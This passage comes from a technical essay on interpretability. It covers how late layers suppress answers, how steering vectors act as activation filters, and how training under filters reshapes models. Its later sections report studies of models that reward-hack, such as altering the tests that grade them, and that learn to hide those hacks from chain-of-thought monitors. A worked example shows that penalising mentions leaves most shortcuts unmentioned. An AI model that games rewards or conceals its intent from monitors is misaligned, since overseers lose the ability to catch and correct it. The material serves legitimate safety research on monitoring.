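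Activation patching on 250 prompts helps locate the suppression. Rana replaced the residual stream at the position that predicts the answer with its value from the run without the instruction. In successes, patching after layer 25 or earlier raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07. Patching after layer 26 raised it by 0.24, and patching after layer 27 raised it by 0.38.

The last figure would be the same whatever the mechanism, because replacing the state after the final layer reproduces the other run's output. The earlier figures are more informative. When the replacement came after layer 25, the last two layers could still attend to the instruction at earlier positions, and they removed most of the support that the replacement had restored. Very late layers in this model can therefore suppress an answer that has already formed, and here they do so because the user asked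 for it.

In failures, the same replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15. The 250 prompts covered the full range of P₀, and the failures included prompts on which the model would seldom have used the word without the instruction. On those prompts, naming the word often made the model more likely to use it. Overall, the instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

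### Told not to think of a word

In these experiments, the forbidden word is the answer to the question. In a task from Lindsey's work on introspection, the word is unrelated to what the model has to write. Lindsey told a model to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about the word, and measured how closely the residual stream aligned with a vector for that word during copying.

A 2026 replication covered 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. When told to think about a word, every model represented it more strongly than unrelated words. When told not to think about it, the models represented it about as strongly as unrelated words, though often slightly more so. This difference in strength between the two instructions generally appeared in the second half of the layers and showed no clear trend with model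 size.

The instruction "don't think about it" thus left little for a later layer to override, whereas a forbidden "Paris" can approach the top of the ranking before it falls. Telling a model to avoid a word seems to make that word a strong internal candidate mainly when something else in the prompt calls for it. The comparison is loose because the first method measures alignment with a concept and the second measures the probability of a token.

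In the largest Qwen models, the word that the model had been told to think about faded again by the final layer. The correct output was the copied sentence, which the Qwen and Gemma models usually got right, so the late layers were removing a word that didn't belong in the text. Someone looking only at that word might call this late suppression.

### Wrong in the middle and right at the end

In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) studied 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that late layers also sometimes correct a wrong answer that the middle layers favour. The main test used 278 pairs of contexts that differ only in one element, such as a "not", that reverses the right answer.

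At each layer ℓ, Deng reads the logits of the two candidate answers in both contexts and takes a difference of differences:

mₐ(ℓ) = zₐ(pos) − zₐ(neg)

m_b(ℓ) = z_b(pos) − z_b(neg)

DiD(ℓ) = mₐ(ℓ) − m_b(ℓ)

Here a and b are the two contexts, and pos and neg are the candidate answers, with pos right in context a and neg right in context b. In an invented example, a prompt says that a shop is open or not open, then asks whether a customer can go in.

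| Layer | Context | Logit of "yes" | Logit of "no" | Difference | DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Open | 3 | 1 | 2 | |
| Middle | Not open | 4 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Final | Open | 6 | 2 | 4 | |
| Final | Not open | 1 | 5 | −4 | 8 |

At the middle layer, "yes" leads in both contexts. An ordinary logit lens would show a right answer for the open shop and a wrong one for the closed shop, but both readings might come from a general preference for "yes". The subtraction cancels that preference and leaves −1, which means that adding "not" has made "yes" more likely when it should have made it less likely. By the final layer the sign is right. Deng calls the furthest the value falls below zero between 25% and 90% of the way through the network the "wrong-dip", which is 1 in this example.

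The dip is a maximum over many layers, so random fluctuations will produce some dip even in a network that never favours the wrong answer. The logit lens also adds errors. Deng therefore also copied the middle-layer state into a neutral prompt and checked whether it pushed the model towards the wrong token, as in Patchscopes. For Llama, the dip was 0.72 with the logit lens but only 0.023 with this causal test. The comparison between model families uses the causal test.

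The table shows how much larger the causal dip was in each instruction-tuned model than in its base model. The t statistic compares the change with its variation across pairs, and values above about 2 or below about -2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Model | Change in dip | t |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
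| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.058 | 3.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | −2.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | −1.29 |

Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters depend more on late correction than their base models do. The effect is smaller in Mistral and slightly reversed in Llama, so training a model to be an assistant doesn't always produce it. It probably depends on how each company trained its models, although the families also differ in other ways. The outputs don't reveal these differences, because every model got at least 97% of the pairs right.

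To test whether the late layers do the correcting, Deng set the contributions of the last 15% of layers to zero. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the negation pairs fell only from 98% to 95%. As the theory predicts, the answers that changed were concentrated among pairs with larger dips. Answers changed on 11.0% of the third of pairs with the largest dips and on none of the third with the smallest. On pairs about who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%.

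This supports late correction on particular items, but the last layers add little accuracy on this task. Without them, the network still distinguished the two contexts correctly for nearly all the negation pairs. The test is also easy to pass, since the right answer only has to score higher in one context than in the other and needn't be the model's most likely token.

### Counting losses and rescues together

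Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens only to wrong answers and found that the right answer lost its lead in the late layers. In Deng's models, which were at least 97% accurate, the wrong answer lost its lead in those layers. The two results are compatible, because the choice of items largely determined which change the researchers could observe. A question that ends in a wrong answer can show the correct answer being lost but not recovered. At that accuracy, no more than about eight of Deng's 278 pairs could have shown a loss.

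Suppose a researcher reads an answer from a middle layer and again from the final layer on 1,000 questions:

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Middle answer right | 500 | 50 |
| Middle answer wrong | 250 | 200 |

Someone who studied only the 250 final errors would find that late layers had spoiled a right answer in 20% of them and had never helped. Someone who studied only the 750 right answers would find that late layers had rescued a third of them and had never done harm. The full table shows accuracy rising from 55% to 75%:

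final accuracy − middle accuracy = share rescued − share lost

Looking only at failures can also make a normal part of processing seem to be their cause. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of the failures, but also in 93% of the successes, so this alone doesn't explain why the instruction failed. Rana acknowledges that the first version of the paper, which proposed a classification of failures, hadn't measured how often the supposed signs of failure appeared in successes.

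*Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) examines both right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions by counting which option each attention head in a layer favours. In a 28-layer model, all 28 heads in the first layer favoured option A. Somewhat before the midpoint of the network, up to 25 of a layer's 28 heads favoured "I don't know", whether the final answer was right or wrong. Someone studying only the errors might have attributed them to that shift. Right and wrong answers differed in how far the heads agreed in the last third of the network. The paper does find cases where late layers replace a correct middle-layer choice, but it describes most errors as a failure to settle on an answer.

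Experiments in which a model stops early and answers from a middle layer give some evidence on whether late layers lose more correct answers than they recover. If they do, stopping early should improve accuracy. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) tested this on grade-school mathematics with Qwen3-8B, letting the model stop once a layer's logits were similar enough to the final ones. With a loose criterion, the model skipped many layers and became much less accurate. Tightening the criterion restored the accuracy, but the model then skipped fewer layers.

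The late layers often replace predictions that aren't worth keeping. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), early layers tend to rank common words highest, and later layers replace them with words that fit the context. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) likewise finds that the answer's probability rises through the middle of the network and often sharply near the end, but cautions that this isn't a rule for every task.

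These comparisons probably exaggerate the improvement, though, because reading a middle layer as if it were the last can miss a right answer that is already there. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) supports this possibility, concluding that many layers in the second half of the network only refine the final probabilities and don't build new features for later layers to use.

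Patching doesn't fully avoid the problem. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) copied activations from a standard wording of a question into a run with a different wording. Between 40% and 50% of the way through the network, this recovered the right answer at a rate only 0.02 higher than activations from another question did. In the final quarter, the rate was 0.80 higher. But a state copied that late may carry the finished answer almost directly into the output, so we can't tell from the rise when the network computed it.

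*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) counts the predictions that each layer fixes and breaks, in models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. This is the right kind of count, but the paper judges intermediate predictions against the model's own final text, which favours the layers closest to the output. A fair count would use independently known answers and a readout that had passed its controls.

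On this evidence, late layers improve answers on average, partly by correcting them and partly by turning information already present into a usable output. They also make some right answers less likely, most clearly in response to an instruction or a misleading cue in the prompt. An operator who switched off the late layers to recover those answers would probably lose more right answers than they gained.

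## Filters that alter activations while the model runs

An activation edit, such as the steering vectors that Anthropic planned to use in Claude Fable 5, changes activations during the model's forward pass, unlike a text classifier or a decoding mask. Whether it overrides an answer depends on the mathematical operation it applies and on how later layers process the changed activations.

### Adding a vector and removing a component

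Let h be the residual stream at some layer and position, v a vector of length one, and α a number that sets the strength. An operator can add a vector,

h′ = h + αv

or remove the component along it,

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Amnesic probing uses removal as a test, but an operator could equally apply it to every request.

Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates, and v = (1, 0) tracks how strongly a prompt concerns chemistry. An operator who wants to weaken the model's chemistry could add −3v or remove the component along v. For one prompt about making soap and another about baking bread, the results might be:

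| | Soap | Bread | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original state | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 0) |
| After adding −3v | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) | (2, 0) |
| After removing the component along v | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |

Addition preserves the difference between the prompts, and anyone who knows α and v can undo the addition. Once removal has eliminated that difference, nothing computed from this state alone can distinguish soap from bread. Neither operation changes the second coordinate.

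An edit can still affect content that the operator didn't target. Suppose the later layers read support for some answer along u = (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with v. For the soap prompt, this support is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, and either edit lowers it to 1.6. For the bread prompt, it starts at 2.2. The addition lowers it to 0.4, but the removal lowers it only to 1.6.

A large addition can also greatly weaken the other information that later layers receive, because attention modules and MLPs read a rescaled copy of the residual stream. Adding −30v to the soap state gives (−27, 2). If the rescaling sets the length to one, the second coordinate falls from 0.55 to 0.07, though the information is still there.

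The usual way to find v is to subtract the average activation for prompts without some property from the average for prompts with it, then scale the result to length one. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to get a refusal vector this way. They also trained vectors directly to make the desired responses more likely. A vector can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many candidate concepts, called latents, each with its own direction.

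### How later layers respond

Cheng and colleagues traced how a refusal vector reaches the output by comparing runs with and without it and scoring each connection between components by how much of the difference it carried. In three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, about 8–11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the vector's effect on the logits. Random sets with twice as many connections recovered less than 10%. Vectors found by different methods pointed in fairly different directions (cosines of 0.10 to 0.42) but worked through mostly the same connections.

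The vector mostly changed what attention heads carried and what MLPs computed. Its effect depended little on changing where the heads attended, since freezing all the attention scores reduced its performance by only 8.83%. Part of the reason may be that Cheng and colleagues added the same vector at every position. Leaving aside rescaling and the encoding of word order, this shifts every key equally, which adds the same amount to all of a query's scores and leaves the softmax output unchanged. Attention mattered more in Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, where the intervention changed only one region of the sentence.

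An edit near the end of the network passes through fewer layers before the output. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector added at the second-to-last layer worked by changing the logits directly and through the final MLP, largely bypassing attention.

Later layers can also weaken an edit. Hahami and colleagues tracked injected vectors through Llama-3.1-8B and found that the component along the injected vector shrank over the following layers, so those layers must have added something in the opposite direction. The angle between the edited and unedited residual streams also shrank, but this alone is weak evidence of correction, because the residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, which makes a fixed disturbance relatively smaller.

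By then, the edit may already have affected other parts of the model. When Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences, the model could identify that sentence up to 88% of the time. With five sentences, all 32 attention heads in the layer after the injection shifted their attention most strongly towards the injected sentence. The original disturbance can therefore fade after other components have used it.

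Networks generally resist small disturbances. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations in an early layer of six models and measured the change near the end. Small rotations had little effect. Rotations toward a direction associated with a concept, such as gender, took effect at smaller angles than rotations toward a mixture of two such directions. Their fitted curve implies that, for two equally sensitive directions, a rotation toward an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than one toward either direction alone to have the same effect. Random directions showed no such advantage over their mixtures.

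None of this requires a mechanism for detecting steering. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that in ordinary runs, a layer often partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, especially in the first two-thirds of the network. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) found that early and middle layers could reduce the effect of faults injected into the computation, but faults in the final layers had too little computation after them to be corrected.

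### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Some models also visibly recover while they are being steered. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday tasks while adding the direction of an unrelated latent at every generated token. They call this recovery endogenous steering resistance. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining probability while being steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation that still mentioned an optical law.

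The researchers set the steering strength for each latent so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Another language model scored the responses and counted a new attempt only where the text explicitly started over. Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of responses and improved in 3.8%. The recovery rate was below 1% for Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Without steering, none of the models started over in 7,892 trials.

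The gap between models may not be due to size. The researchers steered the largest model at a layer 41% of the way through the network, and the others at 48–62%. They chose the earlier layer partly because it made recovery easier to study, and it left more layers to correct the disturbance. The measure also excludes any recovery that isn't stated in the output.

McKenzie and colleagues looked for the components involved by comparing latents on answers that matched their questions and on answers shuffled between questions. They selected 26 latents and removed their contributions during steering. As a control, they removed random latents that were active about as often and as strongly as the selected ones.

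| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Started over | Started over and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected latents removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Random latents removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The selected latents therefore contribute to recovery, but most recoveries still happened without them. It is also unclear whether they detect irrelevant text, since several were more active when the answer was on topic. In a check on 20 new questions, removing all 26 latents reduced recoveries from 5.0% to 3.8%, or from about 12 responses to 9, but the check is too small to add much evidence.

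### Monitoring or ordinary error correction

A model might recover by detecting a problem in its activations or by responding to the off-topic text it has already written. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering. The unsteered model started over in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. So the text alone can trigger a restart, and steering seems to make recovery harder.

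McKenzie and colleagues also asked whether the model stays on topic after a correction because its recent text is relevant. Under continued steering, responses with no relevant opening scored 8.7 on average, and responses that continued from an opening that was relevant and written without steering scored 30.4. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. The researchers conclude that recent relevant text explains about half of the improvement and suggest that internal mechanisms may contribute to the rest.

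I think this comparison exaggerates the unexplained half. The corrections came from episodes of successful recovery, so the text after them was already selected for success, while the continuations of the other openings were not. A fairer test would restart generation just after each corrective phrase and score the new continuations.

The selected latents became more active before the model wrote its correction, but this too could be a response to the irrelevant text. Telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also led to more restarts, but the share that improved the answer stayed about the same. On the whole, these results fit ordinary correction of text better than monitoring of activations, though the model may do some of both.

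Recovery also doesn't show that the steered activations contained the right answer all along. The steering applied only to generated tokens, so the cached keys and values for the question were unedited, and the model could use them to compute the answer after a restart.

### Uneven effects across models

An edit that works in one model may do little in another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested methods for steering task performance on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks included translating words and naming capitals.

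Two of the methods try to replace worked examples in the prompt with a vector. One adds a function vector, which is the sum of selected attention heads' average outputs on prompts with examples, to the residual stream. The other replaces the residual stream at one layer and position with a task vector, which destroys whatever the model had computed there. The table shows the share of model-task combinations in which each method recovered at least a given fraction of the model's accuracy with five examples.

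| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Function vectors failed to recover half the accuracy in about a quarter of the combinations, even with the strength, layer and number of heads chosen for each one. In Mistral-7B, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads. The best layer also varied widely between models and tasks.

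The third method, DoLa, does not change the activations. It favours tokens whose probability rises most between an earlier layer and the last one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 26% to 32%, left Llama 3 8B at 32% and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. Da Silva and colleagues found that right and wrong answers began to gain probability at the same layer, so the contrast with earlier layers was of little use.

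These experiments don't cover refusal or other safety behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on 67 behaviours, some related to safety, in three models. Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 52 of the 67 in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Effects on other behaviours

Ong and colleagues then measured how steering each of these behaviours changed the others. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. However, language models did the scoring, and human ratings agreed with their ordering on only 4 of 15 main behaviours.

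Overlap between directions, as in the chemistry example, can't explain all of this. Overlap is symmetric, but in 18–26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways, the effects had opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. An operator therefore can't assume a vector is safe just because it is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction.

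A filter can weaken another safeguard. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, steered models to be more willing to accept correction and tested them on harmful requests. Gemma-3-4B complied with 42% of these requests and Gemma-3-12B with 35%. The rates fell to 14% and 13% when they replaced the MLP at the steering layer with one trained to preserve the original responses to harmful requests under steering. They attribute such side effects to features that share coordinates. The improvement doesn't establish this, because they trained the replacement to prevent the side effect whatever its cause.

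### One edit, several possible outcomes

Suppose an operator adds a refusal vector in a middle layer while the model processes a prompt it would otherwise answer. If later layers carry the vector to the output and raise the refusal's logit, the result is redirection. If the vector causes later layers to lower the answer's logit, the result is suppression. If later layers cancel the vector before it has other effects, the model still answers.

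The edit might also prevent the answer from forming. Minder and colleagues found that remembered answers arrive mainly in layers 13 to 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. An edit at layer 10 could therefore stop the model from retrieving an answer, while an edit at layer 25 would act on one that was mostly in place. So knowing that an operator used a steering vector isn't enough to tell whether it overrode anything, even if we also know α and v.

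The operator can tell whether the filter overrode the model's computation more easily than with a learned refusal, because the operator can run the same prompt with the edit switched off. The protocol for a suspected override then applies, but readouts taken just after the edit need careful interpretation. In the chemistry example, the subtraction alone lowered support for the answer from 3.4 to 1.6, before any later layer had processed the edited activations.

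The comparison also gets harder after the first token, because the two runs may continue from different text. To avoid this, Cheng and colleagues ran the steered and unsteered models on the same response and compared their predictions at each position.

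## How training under a filter changes the model

When developers use a filter during training, its outputs change the model's weights. Removing the filter afterward therefore doesn't restore the original model, whereas switching off a steering vector does. For example, developers could train a model against a text classifier until the model declines on its own. The learned refusal would remain after they removed the classifier.

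### From a rejected output to a changed weight

Developers can train against a filter in two ways. They can remove the outputs it rejects from the training data, or they can let the model produce such outputs and give them a lower reward. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe the usual objective as a reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They write a reward with a filter penalty as r − λs. If the filter reads only part of the text, the objective becomes

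J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) − λ s(f(y)) ] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt and y is everything the model writes in reply, including any reasoning. The task reward is r, f(y) is the part of the text that the filter reads, s is the filter's score for forbidden content, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The model with weights θ gives each reply the probability π_θ(y | x), π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the cost of moving away from it. Differentiating gives the policy gradient:

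∇J = E[ a(y) Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) ]

a(y) = r(x, y) − λ s(f(y)) − β log( π_θ(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

The training program samples a reply y, calculates a single number a(y) for the whole reply, and uses it to weight the update for every token. A positive number makes the tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The penalty for a rejected answer therefore also affects tokens the filter never received, such as the reasoning before the answer.

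In the earlier example, the answer token A has a probability of 0.936, the refusal token R has 0.047 and the unrelated token B has 0.017. If the reply is one token long and the filter penalises only A, the penalty's gradient is −0.060λ for A's logit, +0.044λ for R's and +0.016λ for B's. A small step along this gradient lowers A's logit and raises R's, both relative to B's, so it combines suppression of the answer with redirection towards refusal.

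Training can change the logits only by adjusting the weights in all the layers that contribute to them, so an early layer might stop retrieving the answer or a late one might start cancelling it. Two networks with the same output probabilities for every text have the same value of J, whatever their layers compute. The objective therefore doesn't determine how the layers change, which depends on the starting weights, the data and the optimiser.

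Starting weights can affect the result of training even when models behave alike beforehand. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model that differ in the last part of their pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates good answers, the six scored within a few points of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction following. After the same direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, they diverged in how often they refused harmful requests, and one refused significantly more than four of the other five. The versions had evidently already differed in a way the first tests missed, though other outputs might have shown the difference.

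### Penalising an act or a mention of it

What the filter reads has a large effect on the outcome. A coding model might solve a problem properly or take a shortcut, such as altering the tests that grade its work. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking. The objective above has a known best solution, which Bhalla and colleagues use in their analysis:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp( [r(x, y) − λ s(f(y))] / β )

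Training multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that depends on the reply's reward and penalty. In an invented example, the model takes a shortcut in half of its replies. Its reasoning mentions the shortcut in 80% of the replies that take it and 20% of those that don't. The reward multiplies the weight of every reply that takes the shortcut by 10, and the penalty divides the weight of every reply the filter catches by 10.

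| Training | Replies that take the shortcut | Shortcuts that the reasoning mentions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% |
| Reward only | 91% | 80% |
| Reward, with a filter on shortcuts in the code | 50% | 80% |
| Reward, with a filter on mentions in the reasoning | 77% | 29% |

The filter on reasoning removes most mentions of shortcuts but few of the shortcuts themselves. Even an unlimited penalty on mentions would leave shortcuts at 71%, because replies that take a shortcut without mentioning it would still get the full reward.

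With the filter on the code, the model still mentions the shortcut in its reasoning in 80% of the replies that take it. But it mentions the shortcut in 50% of all replies, compared with 75% after training on the reward alone, because fewer replies take it. A drop in suspicious reasoning can therefore mean that the behaviour itself has become rarer, but confirming this requires checking the code separately.

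The formula describes an ideal end point that real training may not reach. It also treats each reply separately, but in a real network the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. Penalising a phrase in answers could make it rarer in the reasoning too, even if the filter never reads the reasoning.

### Three possible results

If training makes forbidden content disappear from what the filter reads, the model may have stopped forming the content, may still form it without expressing it, or may express it in a form that the filter misses. Researchers who keep a checkpoint from before the training can compare it with the trained model on the same prompts.

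| Result | Readout after training | Intervention or check that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The content no longer forms | Falls to the level of the controls | Copying in the earlier checkpoint's activations restores the content, but removing late components doesn't |
| The content forms but isn't expressed | Stays above the controls | Removing the components that lower it, or that raise a rival, brings it back |
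| The content takes a form that the filter misses | Stays above the controls | An independent check finds it in the text or in what the model does, and removing it from the activations changes that behaviour |

A readout fitted to the earlier checkpoint can fail on the later one because training has moved the content to a different direction. Researchers should therefore fit a new readout and repeat its controls before concluding that the content is gone. Copying activations between checkpoints can also mislead because the later layers may no longer process the old activations the same way.

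The independent check matters most for the last row. For code, it could be a set of tests that the training program never used. Without such a check, a researcher who finds the content in the activations but not in the text might conclude that the model is keeping it out of its output, when the text does contain it and neither the filter nor the researcher detected it.

A comparison model with the same training but no filter penalty is also necessary, because models can learn to conceal reward hacking without a filter. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports training four open models on coding tasks with no objective that rewarded concealment. The models learned to hack the reward, and their reasoning often omitted the hack or presented it as something else. The rate of hidden or disguised hacks was about 30% for two Qwen models and nearly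 100% for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Someone who had trained Llama under a filter, without a comparison model, might have wrongly attributed these omissions to the filter.

### What happens to the visible reasoning

OpenAI tried penalising signs of misbehaviour in a model's reasoning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025), the penalty made explicit signs rarer but left most of the misbehaviour in place, and the models learned to conceal their intent in the reasoning. The last row of the shortcut example shows this pattern. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later OpenAI paper, that visible reasoning may not stay useful for detecting misbehaviour under different training procedures.

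The reasoning alone can't show whether the content is still present inside the model. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduces the effect in open models and examines their activations. The experimenters rewarded the models both for completing a task and for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning. One set of tasks was basic programming problems with honest solutions. In the other, called Largest Island, only hacking could earn the reward. The models learned to write reasoning that looked harmless while they kept hacking.

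Linear probes on the residual stream at the reasoning tokens still caught a high proportion of the hacks after the monitor had stopped catching them. This is evidence that the models still represented something related to the hack. It is weaker evidence that they were holding back a plan to hack. The proportion of hacks caught means little without the false-alarm rate, because a probe that flagged everything would catch them all. In Largest Island, hacking is also the only way to earn the reward, so a probe might respond to features of the task rather than to a plan.

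The probe might also be detecting traces in the text that the monitor missed. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) demonstrates this problem with 200 tasks about security flaws in code. The experimenters fed DeepSeek-14B its own earlier reasoning and trained probes to detect whether particular steps were present. The probes had average AUCs of 0.84 to 0.98, but classifiers that read only the text did about as well. The probes' advantage over these classifiers was also no larger on the model's own reasoning than on analyses by a different model. We might expect it to be larger if the probes were detecting the computation behind the model's reasoning.

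Those models had no training against a monitor, so the result doesn't refute the finding about concealed hacks. But it does suggest training a text classifier on the same reasoning and labels as the probe, as a control. If the classifier also found the hacks, the text would still contain the information, in a form that the original monitor missed. If only the probe found them, the case that the text leaves this information out would be much stronger.

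Whether such content counts as overridden also depends on which part of the output we mean. The filter has kept the hack out of the reasoning, but the model still uses it in the code, which the filter doesn't read.

Developers can update the filter as the model changes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) does this for counselling and creative writing, adding penalties for undesirable habits as they appear during training. This allowed training to continue for longer and produced better responses than training on the reward model alone. The method checks only the model's text, so it can't penalize a habit until the habit appears there. The paper leaves the search for earlier signs in the model's activations to future work.

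### Removing examples before training

Filtering the training data acts before the model has learned the behaviour from it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the fine-tuning examples included reward hacking, the model learned to hack and kept doing so during reinforcement learning. When the experimenters removed every such example and ran the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero throughout.

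Inoculation prompting, in which the model is told during training to exploit the loophole and that instruction is left out afterwards, also nearly eliminated hacking in use. Inoculation and data filtering produce similar outputs but probably different networks. An inoculated model has practised the hack and learned to associate it with the instruction, so the computation is likely to remain available. A model trained on filtered data may never have acquired the habit, although it could still know from pretraining how such hacks work.

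A filter on one stage of training can't remove what the model learns in another. Bhalla and colleagues used text patterns to remove examples of fan fiction on questionable themes from the DPO data for Llama-3.1-8B. The model still tended to write more of this fiction after training. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the earlier fine-tuning data and suggest that related examples left in the DPO data amplified what the model had already learned.

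Training under a filter can also change behavior that the filter doesn't target. In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables one at a time, and the other formatting habits usually became rarer too. Filters based on linear probes seemed to detect formatting in general. Filters based on the narrower latents of a sparse autoencoder had smaller side effects but also reduced formatting less. Useful content could disappear in the same way if it is related to something a filter rejects.

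### Whether refusal keeps its direction

Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether training changes how a model's activations control refusal. Dolci, the open preference dataset they used, contained examples that taught models to comply with unsafe requests. DPO on this data made four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refuse harmful requests less often. The researchers tried to reverse this by filtering the data, adding a refusal term to the reward, and steering the models during training. The refusal term worked most consistently, and increasing its weight could raise refusals above their level before DPO.

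They then took the refusal vector from the model as it was before DPO, added it to each trained model at increasing strengths and measured how often the model refused. For most training methods, the old vector still worked, and refusals rose along an S-shaped curve as its strength increased. The exception was a method that steered the model towards refusal while training it on the preferred answers. This method made the old vector less effective. A new vector calculated from the trained model was also weaker, but the drop was smaller.

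A likely reason is that some of the preferred answers complied with harmful requests. Training rewarded these answers while the vector pushed the model towards refusing, so weights that counteracted the vector would have reduced the loss. When the researchers applied the vector to the rejected answers instead, the weights had less to counteract, and the direction remained usable.

This test measures whether an old vector still has an effect, but not whether the model's own refusals still depend on that direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) makes a more direct comparison using the released checkpoints of an OLMo model. It estimated a refusal direction at each stage from 60 harmful prompts and tested whether removing it reduced refusals. It found no working direction in the base model but found one after SFT, which was closely aligned with the final model's direction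 across the layers.

Removing the direction had a much smaller effect after SFT than at later stages. Models with similar geometry can therefore behave quite differently. The stages differ in both data and training method, so we can't tell from this comparison which one caused the difference.

Together, the two papers suggest that later training often adjusts an existing control for refusal rather than building a new one. They don't show whether the model still computes the answers it refuses to give.

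### Training with an eye on the activations

A filter used in training could read activations as well as text. If it reads a frozen copy of the model, its score still depends only on the text, because the same text always produces the same activations in that copy. If it reads the model being trained and the gradient passes through its score, training can also lower the score by altering the activations. The content might disappear, or it might move to a direction that the filter doesn't read, so a low score would be poor evidence that the content had gone.

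According to the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training but never used their scores as a direct training signal. It did sometimes fix training problems that the probes had revealed, so the probes may have influenced the weights indirectly.

This monitoring showed that the model sometimes represented how its work would be graded without mentioning it. Anthropic studied this grader awareness in a different version of the model that it says differs from the final Mythos 5 in important ways. The company grouped its coding environments by the risk that a model could gain reward by exploiting a model-based grader. It took 50 random tokens from the model's text in each transcript, used a natural language autoencoder to describe the activations at those tokens, and had Claude judge the descriptions.

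Most of the awareness was what Anthropic calls nominal, meaning that the descriptions merely noted a grader. Some was exploitative, meaning that the descriptions suggested the model was considering how the grader would interpret its actions. Both kinds were more common in the high-risk environments and increased there over training, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. A monitor that searched the written reasoning for references to guidelines that weren't in the task also showed an increase, but it flagged far fewer transcripts.

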